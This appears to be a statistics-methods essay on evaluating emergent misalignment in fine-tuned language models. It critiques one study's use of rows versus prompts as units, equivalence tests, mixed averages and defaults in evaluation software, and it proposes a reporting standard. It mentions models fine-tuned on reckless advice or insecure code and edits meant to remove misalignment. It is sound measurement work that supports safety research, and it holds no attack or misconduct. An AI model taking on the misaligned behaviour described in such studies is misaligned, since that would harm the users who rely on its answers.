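Three training runs remain a common choice. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, reports means over three seeds. But scores can vary widely between seeds, as an experiment outside misalignment research shows. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of training data or method that they had measured.

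A bootstrap over these three scores would give an interval of 68.7 to 76.4, while a Student's t interval runs from 62.9 to 84.7. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 if scores are normally distributed. They may not be. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think roughly one run in three may fail and score about eight points lower. If so, there is a 30% chance that none of three runs would fail, which would make the training look stable.

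They calculate that detecting a difference of 6.3 points between two training methods would take about 11 runs of each, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. Most groups cannot do that many, but a few extra runs can still help more than extra prompts. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with 50 samples each, the standard error for new prompts was 2.6 points. If the misalignment rate also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error for a claim about the training method is about 4.8 points with one run, 3.5 with three and 2.9 with ten. With one run and unlimited prompts it would still be 4 points, and the evaluator could not estimate that figure from one run.

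## Tests whose conclusion depends on the unit

Nadaf reports a few results twice, first with 195 rows as the units and then with the 75 prompts the rows come from. Two conclusions change when prompts are the units. One p-value rises above 0.05, and a claim that an effect is negligible no longer holds.

These results use a log-probability margin instead of a judged rate. For each row, Nadaf takes two fixed answers of similar length, one that the judge scored as misaligned and one that it scored as aligned. The margin is the model's log-probability for the misaligned answer minus its log-probability for the aligned answer, measured in nats. A rise in the margin means the misaligned answer has become more likely relative to the aligned one, even if the model would still rarely write it.

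Each of the 75 prompts has two or three of these pairs. There are 195 pairs, so 30 prompts must have two and 45 must have three.

### Flipping signs by row or by prompt

Nadaf compares two versions of a model on the same rows or prompts, which gives one difference per unit, and applies the same sign-flip test that Liu and colleagues ran on their ten content draws. With 75 or 195 differences there are too many sign patterns to try them all, so Nadaf draws 10,000 at random. If $k$ of them give a mean at or below the observed one, the p-value is

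$$p = \frac{k + 1}{10{,}001}$$

This is the one-sided test for an expected decrease. A two-sided test counts every mean at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. The added 1 counts the observed signs as one of the possible patterns, so the p-value is never zero.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the test to the difference between two experimental arms on each task. It notes that the test assumes only symmetry around zero when there is no effect, so the differences don't have to be normally distributed. But the signs must also be independent, and rows from the same prompt tend to be correlated. *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) handles this by flipping the signs of all the observations in a cluster together.

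Four invented prompts with two rows each show the difference:

| Prompt | Change in the margin on each row |
|---|---|
| H | −3, −3 |
| I | −2, −2 |
| J | −1, −1 |
| K | +2, +2 |

The mean change is −1 nat. If the analyst flips the sign of each row separately, 32 of the 256 sign patterns give a mean of −1 or lower, so p is 0.125. If the analyst flips both rows of a prompt together, 4 of the 16 patterns do, so p is 0.25. Flipping rows separately gives the smaller p because it treats the second row of each prompt as new evidence, when that row only repeats the first.

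### A constraint on fine-tuning

Nadaf tested whether limiting where fine-tuning can change a model would reduce misalignment. The training data were 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice. At every training step, the constraint removed the part of the update along eight directions, chosen because three published misaligned models had changed along them. The outcome is the constrained model's margin minus that of a model fine-tuned without the constraint.

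The row test is one-sided. Nadaf does not state whether the prompt test is, but if so, the p-values imply these approximate standard errors and intervals:

| | 195 rows | 75 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in the margin | −0.541 nats | −0.647 nats |
| p-value | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| Implied standard error | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Change divided by standard error | −1.84 | −1.63 |
| Approximate 95% interval | −1.12 to 0.04 | −1.43 to 0.13 |

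A p-value depends on the size of an effect relative to its standard error. Changing the unit of analysis from rows to prompts made the effect 20% larger but the standard error 35% larger, so the ratio moved closer to zero and the p-value rose.

The estimated effect remained when the p-value rose above 0.05. The two intervals largely overlap, and both include zero, since a two-sided test would give the row result a p-value of about 0.066. The figure of 0.052 is also approximate, with a simulation error of about 0.002 from using 10,000 random sign patterns. If the exact value is 0.052, nearly one rerun in five would give a value below 0.05.

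Whether the test is one-sided or two-sided could matter more than the unit. Nadaf's default test is two-sided. If 0.052 is a two-sided p-value, the one-sided value for prompts is about 0.026. That is lower than the 0.033 for rows, so the evidence would be slightly stronger by prompt.

Nadaf averages within prompts before testing, so the comparison also changes both the unit and the weights. An analyst could change only the unit by keeping the row average of −0.541 and flipping whole prompts. If both tests are one-sided and prompts with two and three rows vary equally, that p-value would be about 0.09. Changing the unit alone would therefore weaken the evidence more than the published comparison suggests, and the new weights partly offset this by enlarging the effect.

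Other limits matter more than the exact p-value. On the same rows, the margin is −79.4 for the original model and −34.6 for the unconstrained fine-tuned model, so the constraint reversed only about 1% of the rise. Applying the same constraint to eight random directions changed the margin by −0.149, and Nadaf reports no test of whether the chosen directions did better than the random ones. Each version was trained only once, so neither test covers variation between training runs. The number of answers judged misaligned fell from 158 to 146 out of 700, but that difference is smaller than its standard error even if all the answers are independent.

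### A claim that an effect is negligible

A non-significant result could mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing to tell these apart. The researcher chooses a band of effects too small to matter, then tests two hypotheses, that the true effect lies above the band and that it lies below it. Rejecting both supports the claim that the effect is negligible. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the band. Nadaf uses the stricter 95% interval.

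Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the band in advance, as Nadaf did with ±0.4 standard deviations. The claim concerns an attempt to remove misalignment by editing a model's weights. Nadaf looked for a direction linked to being a misaligned assistant but not to portraying bad characters, such as villains in fiction, and removed it from the weights. The edit's selectivity is

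$$\text{selectivity} = \text{drop in the misalignment margin} - \text{drop in the portrayal margin}$$

Selectivity is the drop in misalignment minus the drop in the ability to write a villain, so a useful edit would have a large positive selectivity. Over rows, misalignment dropped by 0.233 nats and villain-writing ability by 0.460 nats, giving a selectivity of −0.23 nats (p = 0.43). Nadaf describes this figure as standardised in the main text, but it is in nats. The published intervals imply that one standard deviation is about 2.5 nats, so the selectivity is about −0.09 standard deviations and the band is about ±1 nat.

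| | Rows | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Units for misalignment and portrayal | 195 and 120 | 75 and 24 |
| Selectivity | −0.23 nats | −0.30 nats |
| 95% interval in standard deviations | −0.334 to 0.139 | Extends outside the band |
| Smallest detectable effect | 0.335 standard deviations | About 0.54 to 0.68 (estimated) |

Nadaf could claim that any selectivity was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations because the whole interval lies inside the band when computed over rows, but the claim fails when the interval is computed over prompts.

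The smallest detectable effect is the size that a study would detect with a given probability, usually 80%. It is proportional to the standard error, and so to one over the square root of the number of units. Going from 195 units to 75 gives

$$0.335 \times \sqrt{\frac{195}{75}} = 0.54$$

This assumes that prompt averages vary as much as single rows do, and that the number of portrayal units shrinks in the same proportion. In fact it shrinks more, because the 120 portrayal rows are 24 items in five framings each. Allowing for both sets of units gives

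$$0.335 \times \sqrt{\frac{1/75 + 1/24}{1/195 + 1/120}} = 0.68$$

If rows from one prompt agree only partly, averaging them cancels some noise, so the detectable effect increases less. Measured in the original row standard deviations, it would still exceed 0.4 if the intracluster correlation were above about 0.14 in both sets. Nadaf confirms that the detectable effect exceeds the band at the prompt level but does not give its value.

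With a detectable effect of 0.68, the standard error is about 0.24 and the 95% interval is 0.95 standard deviations wide. The equivalence band is only 0.8 wide, so no result could have supported equivalence. Even with a detectable effect of 0.54, the estimate would have to be within about 0.02 of zero to support it. The more lenient 90% interval would not support equivalence either, because its lower end would be about −0.44 or −0.52, below the band's limit of −0.4.

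The width of the band can also change with the unit. Prompt averages usually have a smaller standard deviation than single rows, so 0.4 standard deviations corresponds to fewer nats when the unit is the prompt. A band fixed in nats would avoid this. Nadaf reports that the claim fails under both ways of calculating the variance.

The test did not find selectivity, but it does not support the claim that any selectivity is smaller than the chosen band. The measurement could detect some changes, because removing a related direction without separating out the portrayal part lowered the misalignment margin by 0.42 nats, with an interval that excluded zero.

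In another edit, Nadaf removed a persona component from each of three published misaligned models and compared the drop in the misalignment margin with the drop in a margin for the model's narrow task. This comparison depended much less on the unit, because most of its noise comes from the narrow-task measure, which has 38 prompts with one row each. For the medical model, the published intervals imply that even complete agreement between rows of the same prompt would raise the standard error of the comparison by only about 11%. The misalignment drop on its own was more sensitive to the unit. For one of the three models, its interval excluded zero when computed over rows but not when computed over prompts.

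An effect can also be significant and still fall inside an equivalence band. In the experiment on combining four domains of bad data, Nadaf set the band at ±47.3 nats, and the jointly trained model's extra rise was 12.6 nats, with an interval of 9.3 to 16.0. This interval fits easily inside the band, although an appendix describes it as too wide to fit. The extra rise is therefore reliably above zero and below the size Nadaf had chosen as important.

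### Does the point estimate move?

In the published figures for the weight-editing tests, counting rows separately changed the constraint's effect by 20% and selectivity by about a third. This contradicts Nadaf's claim, repeated for these tests, that counting rows separately leaves the point estimate unchanged.

By the covariance identity, the two averages differ whenever the row count is correlated with the outcome. The 45 prompts with three rows have 69.2% of the weight in a row average and 60% in a cluster average. If $d_3$ is the mean result on those prompts and $d_2$ the mean on the 30 prompts with two rows, then

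$$\text{row average} - \text{cluster average} = \left(\frac{135}{195}-\frac{45}{75}\right)(d_3-d_2) = 0.092\,(d_3-d_2)$$

Solving for the two groups gives:

| Result | Row average | Cluster average | Prompts with two rows | Prompts with three rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change under the constraint (nats) | −0.541 | −0.647 | −1.34 | −0.19 |
| Drop in the misalignment margin after the weight edit (nats) | 0.233 | 0.16 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
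| First step, reframed minus plain data (millions) | −1.636 | −1.593 | −1.31 | −1.78 |
| First step, insecure minus educational code (millions) | 1.364 | 1.297 | 0.86 | 1.59 |

The last two lines measure how strongly the first training update pushes the margin up, in nats per unit step. In the reframing experiment, an added instruction makes the bad behaviour in the training data unsurprising. The instruction weakens the push by 1,636,160 averaged over rows and by 1,593,247 averaged over prompts, a difference of 2.6%. For the comparison of insecure and educational code, the two averages differ by 4.9%. The prompt estimate is smaller in both cases but larger for the constraint and for selectivity, so changing the unit does not move estimates in a consistent direction.

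Nadaf's statement is true of the portrayal margin because each of its 24 items has exactly five rows. Its mean drop is therefore 0.460 nats under either weighting. The whole change in selectivity comes from the misalignment margin, whose prompts have unequal numbers of rows.

The row counts also seem to follow the type of prompt. Nadaf listed the eight standard questions first, then their paraphrases, then the wider set, and cycled through the list to sample 200 rows. With 77 prompts, every prompt would get two rows and the first 46 would get a third. Nadaf then dropped two prompts, which removed five rows. If one had three rows and the other had two, exactly 45 prompts with three rows and 30 with two would remain. So the standard questions and their paraphrases probably all have three rows, while some prompts in the wider set have two.

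The gap of 1.15 nats between the two groups could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the constraint works better on the wider set. The gap is only about 1.4 times the standard error implied by a one-sided prompt test. Even if it is due to chance, the point estimate still changes, because it depends on the correlation between row count and effect in these 75 prompts. That correlation would rarely be exactly zero in a particular sample, even if the two were unrelated across all possible prompts, so the two estimates are guaranteed to agree only when every prompt has the same number of rows.

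## Reporting both averages without mixing them

Nadaf reports that the model trained on four domains of bad data together gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, with a 95% interval of 16.7% to 40.2%. The rate is a row average over 670 responses, but the interval is calculated as if there were only 52 independent responses, because the 670 came from 52 prompts.

### A rate over 670 rows, an interval over 52 prompts

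The interval comes from the Wilson formula, which suits small samples and rates near zero. For a rate $p$ from $n$ independent responses, the limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $p$ = 180/670 and $n$ = 52, this gives the published limits. With $n$ = 670, it gives 23.6% to 30.3%, an interval less than a third as wide.

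Nadaf used 52 because the files from this experiment contain only each model's overall rate, and a cluster bootstrap needs the judgment of each response. An interval based on 670 would treat repeated answers to one prompt as independent. Nadaf discloses the mismatch and calls the interval a conservative bound. For the one model in the experiment that gave no misaligned answers, this interval has an advantage over the bootstrap because its upper limit is 6.9% instead of zero.

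For a cluster average, the number of independent prompts is always a cautious choice of $n$, because the variance of their shares cannot exceed $p(1-p)$. But the 26.9% is a row average, in which prompts with more rows have more weight. If any two responses to the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, a row average over $n$ rows is as precise as an average over this many independent responses:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{n(1-\rho) + \rho\sum_c m_c^2}$$

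The published totals fit 30 prompts with 15 responses each and 22 with 10. The sum of squares is then 8,950, and the interval depends on the correlation:

| Assumption | Effective responses | 95% interval for the 26.9% |
|---|---|---|
| All responses independent | 670 | 23.6% to 30.3% |
| Correlation of 0.43, as estimated for the reference model | 106 | 19.3% to 36.0% |
| One response per prompt (published) | 52 | 16.7% to 40.2% |
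| All responses to a prompt identical | 50 | 16.6% to 40.4% |

The published interval is therefore probably too wide, and in the worst case it is only slightly too narrow.

The same shortcut would fail for the reference model, where eight prompts have 150 rows each and 75 have 12 each. With a correlation of 0.43, its 2,100 rows carry about as much information as 53 independent responses, which is fewer than its 83 prompts. A Wilson interval for its row average of 23.0% would run from 15.3% to 33.2% with $n$ = 83, but from 13.8% to 36.0% with $n$ = 53. Under that sampling plan, the number of prompts overstates the effective sample size whenever the correlation is above about 0.27.

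The prompt count can also overstate the amount of independent evidence when prompts are similar. In the four-domain experiment, Nadaf identifies prompts by their exact text, so paraphrases of one question count as separate prompts. If a model answers the paraphrases alike, the 52 prompts provide less information than 52 unrelated ones would.

### What the individual judgments would have added

A cautious interval is safe for claiming that two rates differ. The jointly trained model's interval lies well above that of a model trained on benign data from four domains, which gave misaligned answers 1.0% of the time (0.1% to 8.7%). That conclusion would hold with either choice of $n$.

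Caution is less helpful when the claim is that two rates cannot be told apart. The four models trained on one domain each had an average rate of 15.4%, and Nadaf concludes that the jointly trained model's 26.9% does not reliably exceed it (p = 0.15). An appendix adds that 15.4% lies inside the jointly trained model's interval, but the interval starts at 16.7%. The p-value matches a comparison of two unrelated samples of 52:

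$$\frac{0.269 - 0.154}{\sqrt{\frac{0.269 \times 0.731}{52} + \frac{0.154 \times 0.846}{52}}} = 1.44$$

The samples were related, because all the models answered the same prompts. With the individual judgments, Nadaf could have compared the models prompt by prompt, which would have largely cancelled out differences between prompts. If the prompts' shares on the two sides of the comparison had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall from 7.9 to 5.7 points and the p-value to about 0.04. The real correlation is unknown, so the p-value of 0.15 is weak evidence that the rates are similar.

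The cluster average can't be calculated either. If each prompt had 10 or 15 responses, the 180 misaligned responses are compatible with any cluster average from 23.1% (all on the larger prompts) to 34.6% (all on the smaller ones). The true figure is probably much nearer 26.9%, but nobody can check. Two counts for each of the 52 prompts (misaligned responses and total responses), or 104 numbers per model, would have been enough to calculate the cluster average, a bootstrap interval for either average, and the paired comparison.

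### Subtracting across conventions

A mismatch between two rates does more damage than one between a rate and its interval, because subtracting them gives a difference that belongs to neither average. At dose 0.30, the injected model has a row average of 50.4%, and the fine-tuned reference model has a cluster average of 27.7%. Subtracting one from the other gives 22.7 points:

$$\underbrace{50.4 - 27.7}_{22.7} = \underbrace{(45.4 - 27.7)}_{\text{gap by cluster: } 17.6} + \underbrace{(50.4 - 45.4)}_{\text{change of weights: } 5.1}$$

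(The differences use unrounded rates.) The last 5.1 points are the difference between two averages of the injected model's own responses and don't depend on the reference model. Comparing the injected model with itself in the same way would also make it look 5.1 points more misaligned.

All the possible subtractions, in percentage points, are:

| Injected model minus reference model | Dose 0.25 | Dose 0.30 |
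|---|---|---|
| Cluster average minus cluster average | −7.9 | 17.6 |
| Row average minus row average | +4.2 | 27.4 |
| Row average minus cluster average | −0.4 | 22.7 |
| Cluster average minus row average | −3.2 | 22.3 |

Mixing the two averages is especially misleading at dose 0.25. The row and cluster averages rank the models in opposite orders at that dose, but subtracting the reference model's cluster average from the injected model's row average makes the models look tied.

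In these examples, the mixed differences fall between the two correct ones because changing the weights moves the two models' rates in opposite directions. When the weights move both rates the same way, a mixed difference can fall outside that range. Nadaf avoids the problem by naming the convention beside each rate and comparing models only within one experiment. A reader who collects rates from several papers can mix the averages unknowingly, since many papers don't name the one they use.

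### What common software computes

A default setting in evaluation software often determines which average is reported. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source package from the research group EleutherAI, combines related subtasks into groups. According to EleutherAI's *Groups & Benchmarks*, the setting `weight_by_size` is true by default, so each subtask counts in proportion to its number of questions. Setting it to false gives every subtask equal weight. If an evaluator enters each prompt as a subtask and each response as a question, the default gives the row average and the alternative gives the cluster average.

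The setting changes the group's score but not its standard error. The source code in EleutherAI's *Groups* always pools the subtasks' variances by size to calculate the error. Suppose one subtask has 1,000 questions, another has 10, and a model scores 50% on both. The pooled standard error is 1.6 points, which is right for the size-weighted score. With equal weights, half the score depends on ten questions, so the standard error should be about 8.4 points, but the package would still print 1.6.

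Evaluation software may also discard repeated responses by default. EleutherAI's *Metrics* describes a step that reduces the scores for each question to a single value, and the default, `take_first`, keeps only the first. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with 50 samples each, the reported rate would be based on 100 responses instead of 5,000, and the standard error would be 4.0 points instead of 2.6. Some metrics use another rule. The built-in exact-match metric uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses succeeds, which differs from both averages.

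Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the cluster average by default. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains that Inspect averages each prompt's scores over repetitions of the test, called epochs, before calculating metrics. The ordinary standard error is therefore calculated over prompts. If the evaluator turns this averaging off, the mean becomes the row average, and the standard error treats every response as independent unless the evaluator names a clustering variable. The metric `frequency()`, which reports the share of each label such as "misaligned", always uses the individual responses.

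One Inspect run can therefore print both averages without labeling either. In the earlier filtering example, if the judge returned no usable verdict on 80 of prompt A's 100 responses, the mean over prompts would be 25% and `frequency()` would give 15%. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the published counts of scored and unscored samples are computed after the reduction, so this run would show two scored prompts and no unscored ones. The 80 missing verdicts would appear only in the records of individual epochs.

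The main settings are as follows, assuming that each prompt is one question in the Harness or one sample in Inspect:

| Setting | What gets equal weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Harness group, `weight_by_size: true` (default) | Prompts | Pooled by size, which fits if the subtasks are fixed |
| Harness group, `weight_by_size: false` | Subtasks | Still pooled by size, so it doesn't fit |
| Inspect, epochs reduced by mean (default) | Prompts (cluster average) | Calculated over prompts, so it fits |
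| Inspect, reduction turned off | Responses (row average) | Too small for new prompts unless `cluster` is set |
| Inspect `grouped()`, `all="samples"` (default) | Prompts | A separate `stderr()` fits if prompts are independent |
| Inspect `grouped()`, `all="groups"` | Groups of prompts | A separate `stderr()` describes the mean over prompts, so it doesn't fit |

Inspect also has an interval that would have suited the four-domain experiment if the judgments were still available. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* describes a Wilson interval that estimates the effective number of responses from the clustered standard error, instead of assuming it equals the number of prompts. Its weakness is that the effective number cannot be estimated when no response is misaligned, so the software uses the number of values it received. For 2,100 responses to 83 prompts, with none misaligned, the upper limit would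 be about 0.2%, or about 4.4% if Inspect had first reduced the responses to one value per prompt.

Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, by default gives every experiment in a group equal weight regardless of size. The company says in its documentation that the resulting comparisons are inaccurate and shows how to weight by size instead. Weighting by size is right if the number of examples in each experiment reflects how much it should count, but not if the number was chosen for convenience.

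### A reporting standard

An evaluator can prevent these errors with seven rules:

1. Name one average as the primary result before the run, and give the reason. A list written to cover different situations usually calls for the cluster average, and a random sample of user traffic for the row average.
2. State the number of prompts, the number of rows and the range of cluster sizes, and say whether paraphrases count as one prompt.
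3. Calculate each interval for the average it accompanies, and say what it treats as a random draw. If that is impossible, as it was for the 26.9%, say so beside the figure.
4. Put the second average in its own labelled column, with its own interval.
5. Subtract or divide rates only within a column. If the models answered the same prompts, base the interval on the paired differences.
6. State which responses the filter affects and whether they stay in the denominator. Report how many responses it affected for each model, and how many prompts had no usable responses left.
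7. Publish the counts for every prompt: responses sampled, responses usable and responses misaligned.

An invented evaluation shows the result. A developer tests a fine-tuned model before and after a remedy, using 100 prompts and 1,000 responses each time. The counts per prompt, which would normally fill 100 lines, follow four patterns:

| Prompts | Responses to each | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
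|---|---|---|---|
| 10 standard questions | 30 | 18 | 9 |
| 10 standard questions | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 other prompts | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 other prompts | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The main table then has one column for each average:

| | Cluster average (primary) | Row average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 20.0% (15.7 to 24.3) | 30.0% (23.7 to 36.3) |
| After the remedy | 11.0% (8.8 to 13.2) | 18.0% (15.4 to 20.6) |
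| Reduction, same prompts | 9.0 points (6.8 to 11.2) | 12.0 points (7.9 to 16.1) |

Each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error of the cluster average is the standard deviation of the 100 shares (or of the 100 differences) divided by 10, and the standard error of the row average comes from Miller's clustered formula. Before the remedy, the squared terms in that formula add up to 810 + 90 + 7.5 + 112.5, or 1,020, so the standard error is √1,020/1,000, or 3.2 points. For the reduction, the formula uses each prompt's difference instead of its misaligned share, and the 12-point average difference instead of the row average.

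A reader who subtracted across the columns would get a reduction of 19 points (30 − 11) or 2 points (20 − 18). The correct reductions, calculated within each column, are 12 points (30 − 18) and 9 points (20 − 11).

In the text, the result could read:

> On 100 prompts chosen to cover different situations, with 5 to 30 responses each, the remedy reduced the average misaligned share per prompt from 20.0% to 11.0%. The 95% interval for this 9.0-point fall is 6.8 to 11.2 points, treating prompts as random draws and both trained models as fixed. The share of all responses that were misaligned fell from 30.0% to 18.0%. No responses were excluded.

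With the counts per prompt, a reader can apply usage weights, merge paraphrases or leave out a doubtful question, but changing the judge's threshold requires the score of every response. If some prompts are too dangerous to publish, a paper can list a code for each prompt instead of its text.

### Selective quotation and a single convention

Publishing both rates makes it easier to quote only the one that supports an argument. A developer could advertise the 11.0% and leave out the 18.0%, and a critic could do the reverse. Testing a remedy under both averages can also raise the chance of a false positive. If the remedy has no effect under either average, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one result is significant can be as high as 10%.

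An author who publishes only one rate can calculate both and pick the better one without readers noticing. Naming the primary average in advance makes this much harder, particularly if only that average is tested for significance. Nadaf follows much of this approach, using the cluster average for the main intervention results and reporting the alternative readings of the injection experiment in an appendix. A newspaper or press release may still quote the wrong average, but labelled columns make the mistake easy to correct.

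No single average suits both hand-written tests and prompts from user logs, which is a problem with the stricter remedy of adopting one across the field. A common average would make papers easier to compare and remove the need for a second column. Most published rates would still not be comparable, though, because papers also differ in their prompts, judges and rules for excluding answers.

A single convention works better for a single benchmark, because its maintainers can fix the prompts, grouping, judge, filter and average together, as they have for MMLU, a test of 57 subjects. According to EleutherAI, MMLU's overall score weights each subject by its number of questions. For a new set of hand-written prompts, the cluster average is a sensible default. If an evaluator also samples every prompt equally often and keeps every response in the denominator, the two columns will contain the same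 rates.
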